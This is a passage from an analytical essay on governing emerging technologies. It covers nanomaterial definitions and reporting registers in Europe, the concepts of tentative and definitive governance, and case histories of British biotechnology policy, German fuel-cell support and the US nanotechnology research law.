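The fifth arena, REACH, had mixed results and clashed with ISO over the meaning of "nanomaterial". In 2011 the European Commission adopted a definition under which at least half of the particles, by number, must normally measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. ISO's definition sets no such proportion and also covers materials with internal or surface structures of about that size. Industry experts objected that the Commission's definition would exclude a powder with 45% of its particles at 95 nanometres and 55% at 105, although nothing important need change at 100 nanometres.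 Delemarle and Larédo think that the dispute reflects a deeper disagreement over whether nanomaterials form one market or many, and that governance could not be stable until that disagreement was resolved.

The dispute also qualifies the argument about distributed innovation. Governments have some ways to influence the technology besides broad incentives, because a definition applies to every branch of the supply chain at once. The definition determines which materials a government can require firms to report, though it cannot direct anyone towards solar cells.

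### What firms reported

Governments first asked firms to volunteer information. Britain's environment ministry, Defra (2009), said it needed evidence before it could regulate, and expected voluntary reporting and a research programme to provide it. Its scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and attracted 11 submissions, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009). The United States opened a similar scheme in January 2008. The same campaign group reported in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that submissions covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that officials thought were probably in commercial production. The group criticised voluntary schemes, but it took these figures from official reports. The Nanotechnology Industries Association says people considered the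 American scheme successful after a year, which is hard to reconcile with such low coverage.

France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone who makes, imports or distributes to professional users more than 100 grams of a nanoparticle substance in a year. In the first round, more than 930 organisations submitted 3,409 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. The number of declarations exaggerates the contrast with Britain, because several firms in one supply chain may declare the same particles, but compulsion clearly produced far more reports. Much of the tonnage was not very new material. *A European nano-registry as a reliable database for quantitative risk assessment* (Pavlicek, Part and colleagues, 2021) lists calcium carbonate, silica and carbon black as the substances France produced most in 2018,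 and industry was using all three long before anyone spoke of nanotechnology.

The early reports were also of very poor quality. The French health and safety agency ANSES, which manages the register, examined 52,000 of them from 2013 to 2017. In *Nanomaterials*, it judged 90% of the data on properties such as particle size unusable and found that only 10% of the reports gave correct information about use.

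Part of the explanation is that firms copy information from their suppliers. A supplier can give its customer a declaration number, and when the customer enters it, the system copies the supplier's description of the substance. Foreign suppliers may file declarations to help their French customers but have no duty to complete them, so one bad entry can spread to many firms. The French environment ministry's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), found that only 8% of declarations in 2025 contained nothing copied from a supplier. Most often, firms had passed the number along five times, compared with about three in earlier years. This is only a rough measure of supply chain length, since firms can also share data in other ways, but it fits the picture of distributed innovation from 2009.

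Since 2022, French producers and importers have no longer been able to answer certain questions with "information unavailable". ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) reports that by 2025 the register could largely trace substances but still gave only a fragmentary picture of uses, workplaces and exposure. ANSES wants firms to report each site separately, with the number of workers, and wants the register to include finished products and waste. Exposure has also been difficult to study by other means. France's public health agency discontinued a surveillance programme in its existing form because collecting the data was too complex, according to *Report on the EpiNano National Program* (Chami, Delabre and colleagues, 2025).

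Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Norway also introduced compulsory reporting, with different rules. The French register would record the titanium dioxide particles that a tile manufacturer buys, but not the finished tiles. Denmark's register covers consumer products, but Pavlicek and colleagues note that it exempts substances with a long history of use in nanoparticle form, including titanium dioxide. The household therefore could not use either register to find out whether its bathroom tiles contain these particles.

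The European Commission decided against a single EU-wide register, partly because of the burden on small firms. In 2017 it set up an online observatory instead, which by 2020 listed 328 substances but no quantities. REACH has required specific information on nanomaterials since 2020, but only above one tonne a year. About half of the registrations in Belgium's scheme were for smaller amounts.

Better reporting does not guarantee that a government will act on it. French law allows the authorities to ask any declarant for data on toxicity and exposure, the information risk assessors most need. According to the ministry's January 2026 report, the authorities had never done so.

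## What makes governance tentative?

Reporting to France's register of nanomaterials is compulsory, but officials have changed which answers they accept. Whether the register counts as tentative therefore depends on whether one considers the duty to report or the answers accepted.

Governance is tentative when it is "a dynamic process to manage interdependencies and contingencies in a non-finalizing way", and when it is more prudent and preliminary than assertive and persistent. This is the fullest definition of the term, and it comes from *The tentative governance of emerging science and technology* (Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad, 2019). *Moving from non-interventionism to industrial strategy* (Hopkins, Crane and colleagues, 2019), a study of British biotechnology policy, quotes it.

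A hypothetical policy helps to separate the parts of this definition. Suppose a health ministry wants to find out whether wound dressings containing silver nanoparticles, which kill bacteria, should become standard in hospitals.

The interdependencies are the ways one actor's choice depends on another's. Hospitals will not order the dressings unless surgeons trust them, and manufacturers will not expand without orders. Water companies may object if silver reaches sewage works, which rely on living bacteria to break down waste. The contingencies are events that may or may not happen, such as bacteria becoming resistant to silver or a rival selling something cheaper.

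The ministry's policy is dynamic if officials keep adjusting it as these things change. It is non-finalizing if no single step settles the larger question. For example, buying dressings for twelve hospitals would not commit the ministry to buying them for the rest. "Prudent" is narrower here than in everyday English. The definition's examples are trial and error and learning in general, so a prudent ministry would start with hospitals that can follow up their patients and expand only if the results were good. The definition's example of "preliminary" is a time limit, such as a purchasing agreement that lapses after three years unless someone renews it.

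A policy can have some of these features without the others. If nobody records infection rates, the three-year agreement is preliminary but not prudent, because the ministry will know no more at the end than at the beginning. A permanent programme can be dynamic if its rules change every year. Private bodies can also govern tentatively, for example when an insurer offers manufacturers cover for one year at a time while it collects data on claims.

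The definition has broadened since the 2010 conference, when the University of Twente described governance as tentative if it was designed to be. The 2019 version also includes governance that people practise tentatively or that evolves that way. This covers the "explorative", "underdetermined" or even "ad hoc" moves that Kuhlmann and colleagues described when announcing the article. They observed that policymakers, firms and campaigners often make such moves because they cannot be sure whether traditional policymaking or newer, deliberative methods will work better.

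It also makes tentative governance harder to distinguish from indecision. If a ministry changes its policy whenever the press criticizes it, its policymaking is dynamic, preliminary and non-finalizing. Prudence is the only criterion that seems to exclude this kind of policymaking, so it probably deserves more weight than the definition gives it.

### The definitive mode

Definitive governance is the opposite of tentative governance. Hopkins and colleagues describe it as more assertive, with policymakers trying to steer a deliberate and predictable course towards specific objectives. In the example, the ministry would declare silver dressings the standard treatment, pay for them in every hospital and set a deadline for all hospitals to comply.

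This need not be reckless. If the evidence is good, further trials only delay a useful treatment. Some people also need rules they can rely on. In *Beyond the Limits to Governance*, Lyall and Tait (2019) say that taking a life-science product through regulation takes more than ten years and costs more than $500 million. A company is unlikely to begin that process if it expects the requirements to change every year, so innovators press regulators for clarity, consistency and stability.

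Tentative measures often depend on definitive ones. The ministry can run a three-year trial partly because permanent laws already cover patient consent, product safety and liability. According to Lyall and Tait, Kuhlmann and colleagues accept that some forms of tentative governance operate in the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase Rip also uses for the effects of unused formal authority. Kuhlmann and colleagues find that emerging technologies require rather tentative approaches, often combined with more definitive ones, and that getting the mixture right is a balancing act.

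They also concede that uncertainty is not unique to emerging technologies, but they think industry, society and governments have become more aware of it, largely through experience with nuclear technology and genetically modified organisms. If so, the demand for tentative governance reflects past disappointments as well as the properties of new technologies.

### When plans turn into something else

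People may plan one mode of governance and end up with another. Kuhlmann and colleagues, quoted by Lyall and Tait, say that a definitive initiative may become tentative in practice, and a deliberately tentative one may push key actors into "tough top-down decisions".

German support for fuel cells, which generate electricity from a chemical reaction, is a partial example of a definitive plan becoming more tentative. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (Budde and Konrad, 2019) follows the policy debate from 1994 to 2011. Policymakers gave substantial support only once hopes for fuel cells had become linked to visions of the future energy system. Supporters of fuel cells then pursued a definitive aim, which was to stabilise that support in case expectations changed. They succeeded, but the rest of the policy still had to adapt, particularly when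 expectations for battery-electric vehicles rose.

The opposite can happen in the invented case. Suppose the ministry sets no limit on silver in waste water because it wants to see what happens first. Hospitals take up the dressings much faster than expected, and a sewage works begins to fail. There is no agreed procedure for slowing the use of the dressings, so the minister orders every hospital to stop using them within a week.

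A tentative measure can also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. The ministry might renew its three-year agreement four times, while hospitals retrain their nurses and a manufacturer builds a factory. After fifteen years the agreement would still formally be temporary, but ending it would be about as hard as repealing a law.

Whether a policy seems tentative therefore depends on when someone judges it, and on whether they judge the plan or its outcome. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the longer one studies a policy, the more likely one is to find flexibility and reversals. As a result, governance may look more tentative in retrospect than it did shortly after the events.

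### How tentative and de facto governance relate

De facto governance covers whatever shapes a technology in practice, while "tentative" describes how someone governs or how an arrangement develops. An arrangement can therefore have either property without the other.

| | Tentative in practice | Definitive in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody designed it** | A hospital trial that officials revise as results come in | A permanent ban that a regulator enforces |
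| **Nobody designed it as a whole** | Surgeons trying different dressings and copying what works | The exclusion of Drexler's molecular manufacturing from respectable nanotechnology |

All four examples are de facto governance if they influence what people do, but only the two on the left are tentative. The exclusion of Drexler is perhaps the clearest evidence that de facto governance need not be tentative, because it was assertive and persistent even though no authority ever made it a rule.

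A measure can also be tentative yet barely count as de facto governance. Britain's short-lived voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials was clearly tentative in design, but it attracted so few submissions that it cannot have shaped much.

The terms "de facto" and "tentative" are easy to confuse because Kuhlmann and colleagues write of an initiative that develops "de facto in a tentative way", where "de facto" just means "in practice". Rotolo and colleagues distinguish the two by mapping existing, de facto arrangements to inform the design of tentative ones, which should support several options for a technology's development.

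### Seven dimensions

Hopkins and colleagues split the contrast into seven dimensions to compare six British policies that helped biotechnology firms raise money and develop products. The dimensions cover what a policy targets, where and when it acts, how it works, how much it commits, what its goals are, and who takes part. The researchers left out "why" because all six policies had the same general purpose. They graded each dimension separately, since a policy can have very definite targets but only a small, short-lived budget.

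The four grades are tentative, more tentative than definitive, more definitive than tentative, and definitive. The grades are relative. A policy graded "tentative" on its budget is more tentative in that respect than most others in the study, and might get a different grade if compared with other policies. Because the grading is subjective, at least two authors considered every decision.

To use the silver dressings as a worked example, suppose the ministry offers small manufacturers £30 million over three years to develop the dressings and test them in twelve hospitals. Officials review the payment rules every six months and can change them, but the goal of cutting wound infections by a fifth is fixed. The ministry wrote the plan after two closed meetings with manufacturers and surgeons. The last column grades this hypothetical plan alongside the six British policies.

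| Dimension | Tentative end | Definitive end | The dressings plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | One part of the innovation system | Many parts of it | More tentative than definitive: it covers funding and research |
| Where is the target? | All sectors | A narrowly defined group | Definitive: only makers of one product qualify |
| How does the process work? | It changes with experience | It is fixed in advance | Tentative: officials can rewrite the rules twice a year |
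| How much does the state commit? | Little | A great deal | More tentative than definitive: £30 million |
| When is support available? | For a limited time | Permanently | Tentative: it ends after three years |
| Which goals? | Flexible | Fixed | Definitive: the target cannot change |
| Who takes part in designing it? | Many stakeholders, openly | A few, in private | More definitive than tentative: two closed meetings |

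A plan's grade for money depends on the policies it is compared with. Among the six British policies, a venture fund set up in 2000 received £20 million from the state, and another policy promised more than £400 million in 2017. The plan's £30 million is fairly modest by comparison. In a study of small laboratory grants, the same amount would be enormous, and the plan would count as definitive on this dimension. Grades from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

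There is also no obvious way to combine the seven grades into one. An average would hide that the dressings plan has a fixed goal, even though its process can be revised and it has an end date. If the dressings turned out to prevent few infections but to heal burns faster, officials could adjust the payments as often as they liked and still be pursuing the wrong target.

### Does broad or narrow targeting count as tentative?

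Hopkins and colleagues contradict themselves on whether broad or narrow targeting counts as tentative. In the table that introduces their dimensions, they class broad, "horizontal" measures as tentative and narrow, "vertical" ones as definitive. In the table of grading criteria, they do the reverse. Their discussion of the cases follows the first table. They call tax relief for investors in any sector tentative in this respect, and the creation of a single state-backed firm, Celltech, definitive. They also count the narrow focus of many research grants under the LINK scheme as definitive. The worked example above uses the first table too. Under the second, the dressings plan would move to the opposite end of the scale.

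A smaller difficulty is that the grading criteria and the introductory table treat what a policy targets differently. The criteria count how many functions of an innovation system a policy addresses, from a list of seven that includes creating knowledge, forming markets and mobilising resources. The table contrasts two kinds of activity, with unrestricted knowledge creation as the tentative example and money for investment as the definitive one. A policy that only invested directly in firms would therefore be tentative under the criteria but definitive under the table.

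Both problems affect dimensions that Hopkins and colleagues added. They say their framework draws on Kuhlmann and colleagues, but describe the breadth of the target and the range of functions as notable additions. The 2019 definition mentions neither, so it gives no basis for deciding which end of each dimension is tentative.

Each reading of breadth suits a different kind of uncertainty. When a government does not know which technology will succeed, broad measures are cautious because they avoid betting on one. Narrow measures are cautious when it does not know whether a product is safe, because they limit any harm to a few places. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to the silver dressings. Paying only for silver is a bold bet on one technology, but trying it in only twelve hospitals is careful about harm. Anyone who uses this dimension should probably first say what the policymaker is uncertain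 about.

### Anticipatory, reflexive and experimentalist governance

Several neighbouring terms also describe ways of governing under uncertainty. They differ in what a decision-maker has to do.

In anticipatory governance, the decision-maker works out what effects a technology might have and prepares for them. The ministry would write scenarios in which bacteria had become resistant to silver. In reflexive governance, the decision-maker also examines the assumptions behind the policy, including their own. Officials might ask why they had treated infection as a problem of dressings when it could equally be a problem of too few nurses. In experimentalist governance, the decision-maker sets a broad goal, lets different places pursue it in different ways, compares the results and revises the approach. Twelve hospitals would try several methods instead of the same one.

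Tentative governance requires less than any of these. The decision-maker only has to act without settling the matter and leave room to revise. Scenarios, self-examination and comparative trials can help, but a minister may also choose a short-term licence simply because the cabinet is divided. Hopkins and colleagues found something similar in the case of Celltech, where the tentative features served partly to pacify people who disagreed about the policy. They think the concept is useful because it covers such cases, which a narrower label would exclude.

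The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises the anticipatory approach. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that people can prepare for the future without knowing even roughly what it will be like. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power plant, and pilots for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They do so because similar accidents have happened before, not because they have foreseen a new era. Trying too hard to imagine the future can make people overlook the present. Fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock, was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers and technology assessors who expected the latest science to determine the future energy mix.

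Nordmann also objects that a technology changes the people who live with it. Future generations will have fitted it into their own values, so he considers it paternalistic to judge it now on their behalf. He is equally sceptical of attempts to solve Collingridge's dilemma by finding the right moment to intervene, because he regards such control over history as an illusion.

These objections apply less to tentative governance, because an end date is useful whatever happens and nobody has to pick the one right moment to act. They still apply in part, because someone has to decide what to monitor. A ministry that counts only infections will not notice silver accumulating in a river, however often it reviews the payment rules.

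In practice the categories overlap, and a formal mandate can be tentative. Fisher (2019), in *Governing with ambivalence*, examines the American nanotechnology programme's requirement for "socio-technical integration", or bringing social questions into the research itself. Policymakers adopted it because they had become more aware that public attitudes, research directions and the path of the technology might affect one another. Fisher describes their approach as self-consciously experimental and anticipatory, and therefore treats it as tentative governance.

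### Is the concept neutral?

Kuhlmann and colleagues intend the term "tentative governance" to be "neutral in normative terms" (quoted in Lyall and Tait). Calling a policy tentative therefore neither praises it nor implies that it will lead to learning or improvement. The cases in Hopkins and colleagues support this, since policymakers' reasons for being tentative included learning, placating opponents and just getting something moving.

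Lyall and Tait doubt that neutrality can be maintained in practice, because much of the public engagement that goes with tentative governance is intensely political. Early consultations may attract people with strong ideological views, and ordinary citizens are not necessarily heard. Discussing a technology while little is known about it can also give it a lasting negative image before anyone has developed a product. Hopkins and colleagues view the concept more favourably, but they too find that openness to stakeholders can help established firms entrench their position. On their scale, wide participation counts as tentative regardless of who dominates it.

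The seven dimensions also leave out who is harmed by a mistake while the authorities are still learning. For example, one country's ministry might provisionally allow silver dressings while another's provisionally bans them. If both measures last three years, cost the same, pursue the same goals and are reviewed every six months after the same consultation, they could receive identical grades on all seven dimensions. But if the dressings are harmful, allowing them harms patients and rivers. If they are safe and effective, the ban costs manufacturers sales and leaves some patients with avoidable infections.

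"Tentative" can be a neutral description of governance, as "temporary" can, but the decision to govern tentatively is not neutral, because any provisional measure has to allow or forbid something in the meantime. The wording of the definition also makes tentative governance sound preferable, since most people would rather be called prudent than assertive.

Kuhlmann and colleagues also go beyond description when they conclude that emerging technologies require rather tentative approaches. This recommendation is compatible with a neutral definition if there is evidence that tentative policies work better. Hopkins and colleagues do not provide that evidence, because they did not evaluate how the choice of mode affected the results of the six policies.

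Lyall and Tait don't want the concept to be neutral. They prefer "adaptive governance" because it focuses on progression and improvement. This usefully makes the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to define improvement. A manufacturer of silver dressings might mean faster approval, while a fishery downstream of a hospital might mean less silver in the water. It seems better to keep "tentative" descriptive and to state separately whom a provisional measure protects and who bears the consequences if it turns out to be wrong.

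## How have governments combined tentative and definitive policies?

Real policies mix tentative and definitive elements about as much as the invented plan for silver dressings does. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Britain, where governments have tried since 1980 to get private investors to fund the development of new medicines. A biotechnology firm developing drugs can go many years without a product to sell. During that time it depends on investors, who receive shares in return for their money and may lose all of it. Investors therefore tend to offer less than firms ask for and less than ministers would like. Hopkins and colleagues followed six policies meant to close this gap and graded each on the seven dimensions described earlier.

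They worked mainly from documents written at the time, such as company accounts, government papers and the financial press, which they trusted more than people's later memories. They also drew on earlier scholarship, and their history of tax relief comes largely from a 2009 doctoral thesis by Josh Siepel. They left out what established drug companies and medical charities did, so their history covers only the state's part in the de facto governance of British biotechnology.

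### Celltech

In the late 1970s, an advisory council asked Alfred Spinks, research director of the chemical company ICI, to report on the commercial prospects of biotechnology. Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government ignored almost all of the recommendations. But it agreed that the state should back a company to commercialise research from public laboratories, reasoning that private investors were not yet interested enough.

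This was an odd choice for a government that wanted the state to fund basic science and leave the rest to the market. The idea suited the National Enterprise Board, an agency that had set up similar companies under Labour and had begun planning Celltech before ministers approved it. The plan changed over the two years that departments and agencies argued about it.

The state expected to pay Celltech £2 million a year for five years, at 1980 prices. Advisers thought this would be enough to test whether the company deserved more money and whether that money should be public or private. Several commercial investors then agreed to join, which cut the state's share to 44% and put the company under private control. Celltech received its funding in small instalments so that the private investors could keep control of its direction. Ministers pressed the Board to sell its shares as soon as it could,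 and by 1986 it had sold them all.

The company's approach was also tentative. Observers thought it resembled a university more than a corporate laboratory in its early years, and it did not settle on developing medicines until 1985. Other small British firms at the time were more likely to be exploring diagnostic tests.

Hopkins and colleagues present Celltech as a definitive policy that quickly became more tentative. Creating one particular company is a very targeted policy, but the commitment was small and short. The sale of the government's shares can also be read as definitive, because selling all of them gave up most of the government's ability to change its mind about the company, and it seems to have pursued the sale with some determination. The five years of funding were supposed to help decide whether later money should be public or private, but ministers appear to have decided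 that from conviction.

Celltech remained the largest British biotechnology firm for nearly 25 years and eventually brought several medicines to market, although its greatest commercial successes came after Belgium's UCB bought it. A second state-backed firm, the Agricultural Genetics Company, followed in 1983, but the government apparently let it wither. The Conservatives grudgingly met an outstanding promise of further funding for Inmos, a semiconductor firm that had received £25 million from the Board in 1978, and then quickly sold the company. A determined government can evidently reverse a commitment that looks definitive if it is willing to risk what the state has already spent.

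### Tax relief for investors

The government's other early policy did not target a particular company or industry. In 1981 the Treasury introduced the Business Start-up Scheme, which gave people tax relief on up to £20,000 a year that they invested in starting their own businesses. The scheme was very new in concept but badly designed, and few people used it. In 1983 the Treasury relaunched it as the Business Expansion Scheme, which offered tax relief to outside investors who backed risky ventures.

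Investors soon found ways to get the relief without much risk. Suppose the relief is worth 30% of the sum invested (an invented rate). Someone who puts £10,000 into a company pays £7,000 after relief. If the company owns flats that keep their value, the investor can eventually sell the shares for £10,000 and make £3,000. Investing in a biotechnology firm brings the same relief, but the investor could easily lose the whole sum, so someone who cares mainly about the tax bill will choose the flats.

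The government changed the rules in 1984 to stop people using the scheme as a shelter for low-risk investments such as property. It also adopted restrictions that could have steered money towards high technology, but reversed them because of competing political goals and lobbying by the financial services industry. By 1988, investors had put £720 million into more than 2,500 firms, an average of less than £300,000 each. The Chancellor suggested that venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, were now meeting the demand. But most of the money in the scheme soon went into property again, and the government closed it in 1993.

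Two successors followed almost at once. The Enterprise Investment Scheme, introduced in 1994, was for wealthy individuals who invest directly in start-ups. It raised only £25 million in its first two years but more than £1 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. Venture Capital Trusts, introduced in 1995, were funds for somewhat more established firms and attracted more than £350 million a year over the same period. By 2001 the trusts, like the first scheme, were supporting safe investments, and changes came slowly. In 2015, 34 years after the first scheme, the government reformed both successors to increase incentives for investing in "knowledge intensive" firms. In 2018 it was consulting on how to target the schemes further.

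These schemes probably helped biotechnology. In the early 1980s Britain had little venture capital, and by 1989 a single firm, British Biotechnology, had raised more than £30 million of it. Venture capital also made firms more credible to stock market investors. But in the early 1990s the London Stock Exchange amended its rules to admit loss-making biotechnology firms, while the American industry was booming. The history does not separate the effect of the tax relief from the effects of these changes.

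### Four later policies

The other four policies have a similar mixture of firm and flexible parts, though not always in the same places.

| Policy | More definitive features | More tentative features |
|---|---|---|
| LINK research grants, from the end of the 1980s | Support over decades, mostly for particular technologies | Small individual grants, and rules that changed between programmes |
| Technology venture funds, 2000 and 2009 | State money for buying shares; by 2009, set amounts for key sectors | No automatic renewal, and a design that officials revised with experience |
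| Catapult technology centres, after a review in 2010 | A fixed mission, and £50 million of public money per centre every five years | Regular evaluations, with a real prospect of merger or closure |
| Life sciences strategies and sector deal, 2011 and 2017 | Precise goals, and state commitments of more than £400 million in 2017 | Unsettled arrangements for leadership, evaluation and later funding |

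Under LINK, industry and the state each paid half the cost of research projects that companies carried out with public laboratories. One programme in applied genetics spread £28 million over 21 projects and eight years. Officials could drop or redesign a programme without ending LINK, which made it a fairly low-risk way to experiment.

The venture funds combined public and private money and left the investing to commercial managers. In 2000, the state's £20 million attracted £106 million from private investors, or £5.30 for each public pound. In 2009, after the financial crisis, £150 million attracted £180 million, or £1.20 for each public pound. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the very difficult market. The 2009 fund reserved £25 million for the life sciences. Critics thought the government had rushed the fund.

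The Catapults were centres that helped companies turn research into products. The state expected each to raise two-thirds of its budget from contracts and competitive bids, so customers had some say in what the centres worked on. The one for precision medicine merged with another Catapult early on.

The 2017 life sciences strategy had the most ambitious goals, including building four British businesses worth £20 billion within ten years. A House of Lords committee called the arrangements for carrying it out "wholly inadequate". Hopkins and colleagues regard these arrangements as perhaps more tentative than definitive because they were still underdeveloped. This seems generous, because the grading does not distinguish between a plan that officials leave open so that they can learn from experience and one they have not finished.

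### How revisable schemes acquire defenders

Officials revised the rules for tax relief many times, but the relief itself became harder to remove. By the 2010s, fund managers had built businesses around it. Hopkins and colleagues think the state's commitment grew partly because of entrenched interests in the financial services industry, which had come to depend on the schemes. The commitment grew even though the schemes were reportedly a rather expensive way to create jobs.

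The government did end a failing scheme in 1993, but within two years it was offering new reliefs to people who invested in small firms. Officials could change who qualified and for how much. They apparently found it much harder to stop offering relief altogether, and the regular reviews didn't require them to consider it. On the seven dimensions, the process was tentative, while the money and the duration became definitive.

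Consultation may have strengthened this. Members of Parliament, civil servants and business groups watched the schemes closely, and the Treasury regularly asked interested parties for their views. A fund manager whose income depends on the relief has good reason to answer every consultation, while a taxpayer who loses a few pounds a year has almost no reason to, and the founder of a company that does not exist yet cannot. Even when a review is open to everyone, most responses can therefore come from people who want the scheme to continue.

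Shared funding can have a similar effect. Ministers wanted industry to help design and pay for the 2017 sector deal, and large firms could afford to contribute more than small ones. The deal was also supposed to help emerging firms, but this approach gave established drug companies more prominence. Hopkins and colleagues worry that these companies could capture the policy, citing the earlier Cancer Drugs Fund. The government introduced that fund after industry lobbying, and critics said it had paid established companies £1.3 billion for expensive drugs of limited effectiveness.

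### The economy mattered as much as the technology

Hopkins and colleagues looked for the expected shift from tentative to firmer policy as a government learns about a new technology, but did not find it. The state was willing to own part of a biotechnology company in 1980, when the field was at its most uncertain. It then retreated to broad tax relief while the number of firms grew, and returned with large targeted programmes after 2008.

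The six policies cannot establish this sequence by themselves, because the researchers chose them to illustrate a history Hopkins had already told in a book with Geoffrey Owen. But some episodes are informative. British biotechnology was in trouble well before the financial crisis. In the late 1990s, several prominent firms' products failed in clinical trials, and ordinary stock market investors lost confidence. In 2003 a joint team from industry and government published a report asking for help, and the government responded mainly with measures that applied to every sector. In 2009 the team published a second report, and this time the government set up an Office for Life Sciences and directed money to the industry.

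The 2008 financial crisis came between the two reports and probably explains much of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because the industry was also in a worse state by 2009, when the team said that investment in biotechnology shares had "virtually ceased". Better evidence of the crisis's influence is that ministers were becoming more interventionist across the economy, which conditions in biotechnology would not explain. They picked out eight technologies for support and agreed to develop strategies with 11 sectors. Theresa May's government went further after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

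Party ideology did not determine the mode either. In 2013 David Willetts, a Conservative science minister, defended the new approach to a party that had long distrusted it. He said that strong science and flexible markets made a good combination, but "like patriotism, it is not enough". Hopkins and colleagues say that political will had no strong influence on the choice of mode. This is hard to reconcile with their account of Celltech, in which a change of government is the main reason the policy became more tentative. It seems safer to say that ideology shaped particular policies, while governments of every persuasion used both modes.

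Different parts of a government may also use different modes at the same time. The Treasury was often indifferent to the fate of any one sector and feared that officials would pick losers. The Office for Life Sciences existed to help one sector, so it had more reason to want firm commitments. When stock market investors left biotechnology, the state became more active, and the two lost chances to coordinate.

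### German fuel cells

Germany combined tentative and definitive policies more deliberately in its support for fuel cells. Budde and Konrad distinguish between adjusting a policy after expectations have changed and designing it in advance to withstand such changes, and German policymakers did some of each.

The federal government set up a national programme for hydrogen and fuel cells in May 2006. *Introducing Hydrogen as a Future Fuel* (Ehret and Bonhoff, 2010) describes its finances from the perspective of the agency that managed it. The transport ministry committed €500 million for demonstration projects and the economics ministry €200 million for research. Companies and other organisations running the projects were to contribute about €700 million more, for a total of €1.4 billion from 2007 to 2016. A budget fixed for ten years gives firms some assurance that funding will continue after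 a disappointing year, and it was probably one of the main ways supporters protected fuel cells in case enthusiasm faded.

The programme's spending priorities stayed more open. A council of 18 people from politics, science and industry was responsible for updating its development plan. The plan of April 2007 had little detail on where the hydrogen would come from, so the transport ministry and the agency commissioned a study of possible sources. The agency then drafted a strategy paper that put wind power and biomass ahead of coal and natural gas, partly because the technologies for using coal were unproven. In December 2009 the council decided to revise the plan on the basis of this paper. By March 2010, three demonstration projects and one study on hydrogen production, together worth €14 million, had final approval and were under way.

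Expectations were already moving towards battery-electric cars. In March 2009 the same agency took on a transport ministry programme for electric mobility in model regions. The federal government also issued a national plan for electric mobility that year. According to *Community evolution in patent networks*, an article on innovation in the car industry, the plan scheduled market preparation up to 2011 and a mass market by 2017–2020. The government thus added support for batteries while keeping its promise on fuel cells. This kept both options open, as Collingridge would have advised, but the government had to fund both.

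*Networks of Expectations and Visions in the Governance of Hydrogen Technologies* (Filip and Kriechbaum, 2025), a conference paper covering 2005 to 2023, describes the support for hydrogen as stable for almost two decades despite changing expectations, while support in other countries was more volatile. Supporters wanted this stability, but it does not show that they were right. Steady funding might have sustained a good technology while people were too pessimistic about it, or protected a poor one from justified doubt.

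It is also somewhat unclear how much the expectations themselves influenced policy. The link with a future energy system, which Budde and Konrad emphasise, may have persuaded policymakers. Or policymakers may have wanted to help the car industry for other reasons and used the link as a respectable justification.

### Integrating social research into nanotechnology

In the United States, Congress included a tentative requirement in a mainly assertive law. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, was meant to speed up research and bring its results to market. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, describe the pressure behind it. Federal spending on nanotechnology had risen from $116 million in 1997 to $770 million in 2003, at least 30 countries had national programmes or activities, and officials worried that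 America had no clear lead. One witness told a congressional committee that failing to develop the technology would be unilateral disarmament.

Congress was also afraid of a public backlash. Opposition to nuclear power had cost that industry a lot of money, and many people blamed public attitudes for the disappointing profits from genetically modified crops. Six days after the signing, a senior Commerce Department official said that the government had to identify legitimate ethical and social issues early "as a business proposition".

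The Act therefore required the programme to ensure that researchers considered ethical, legal and environmental concerns while developing the technology. The passage, reproduced on the blog Technopolis (2004), combined firm requirements with a qualified one. Congress required a research programme on these concerns and required the new nanotechnology centres to include activities that addressed them, but it asked for research on the concerns to be part of nanotechnology research only "insofar as possible". The concerns it named included the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity.

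The new requirement was supposed to let engineering and social science research influence each other, whereas an earlier approach would have asked social scientists about the consequences only after engineers had finished their work. A chemist choosing between two coatings, for instance, might hear about a likely problem with one before building a process around it. Fisher notes in *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research* that this had no clear precedent, so Congress could hardly have prescribed a method.

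In *Governing with ambivalence*, Fisher argues that this integration was a way to manage how public attitudes, research and technology affected one another. Policymakers could not fix any of the three in advance, but they could require people to pay attention to these interactions. Similar requirements later became central to "responsible innovation", which asks researchers to consider the social effects of their work as they do it.

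Fisher's case is good evidence that lawmakers can knowingly choose a tentative approach, but weaker evidence that the approach changed any research. A laboratory director who does very little can say that very little was possible, and the Act's wording gives officials no obvious way to disagree. Phelps and Fisher put the federal funding authorised for the Act's promotional side at more than $6.5 billion for the fiscal years 2005 to 2009. Fisher and Mahajan see an unresolved tension between the Act's two aims, since a scientist who pauses to consider an objection may fall behind in the race that the Act requires the programme to win.

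### What the histories can establish

These studies show clearly how and why governments combine the two modes, but they do not establish that tentative policies work better. The British study did not test this, and neither the German nor the American study compares a tentative policy with a similar definitive one.

Even the finding that every British policy was mixed is not very surprising, because random grading would probably produce it too. If a coin toss decided whether a policy fell in the tentative or definitive half of the scale on each of the seven dimensions, only one policy in 64 would fall in the same half on all seven, and there would be about a 91% chance that all six policies came out mixed. The grades are also relative, so they tend to spread out on each dimension. The detailed histories are therefore better evidence than the grades. They show, for example, that the rules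 for tax relief stayed flexible while the relief itself became entrenched, which a count of mixed grades would not reveal.

The trend towards definitive policy also depends on how policies are graded. Hopkins and colleagues are inconsistent about whether narrow targeting counts as definitive or tentative. If it counts as tentative, the turn to particular sectors after 2008 made policy more tentative in its targeting, although the larger sums of money would still count as definitive.

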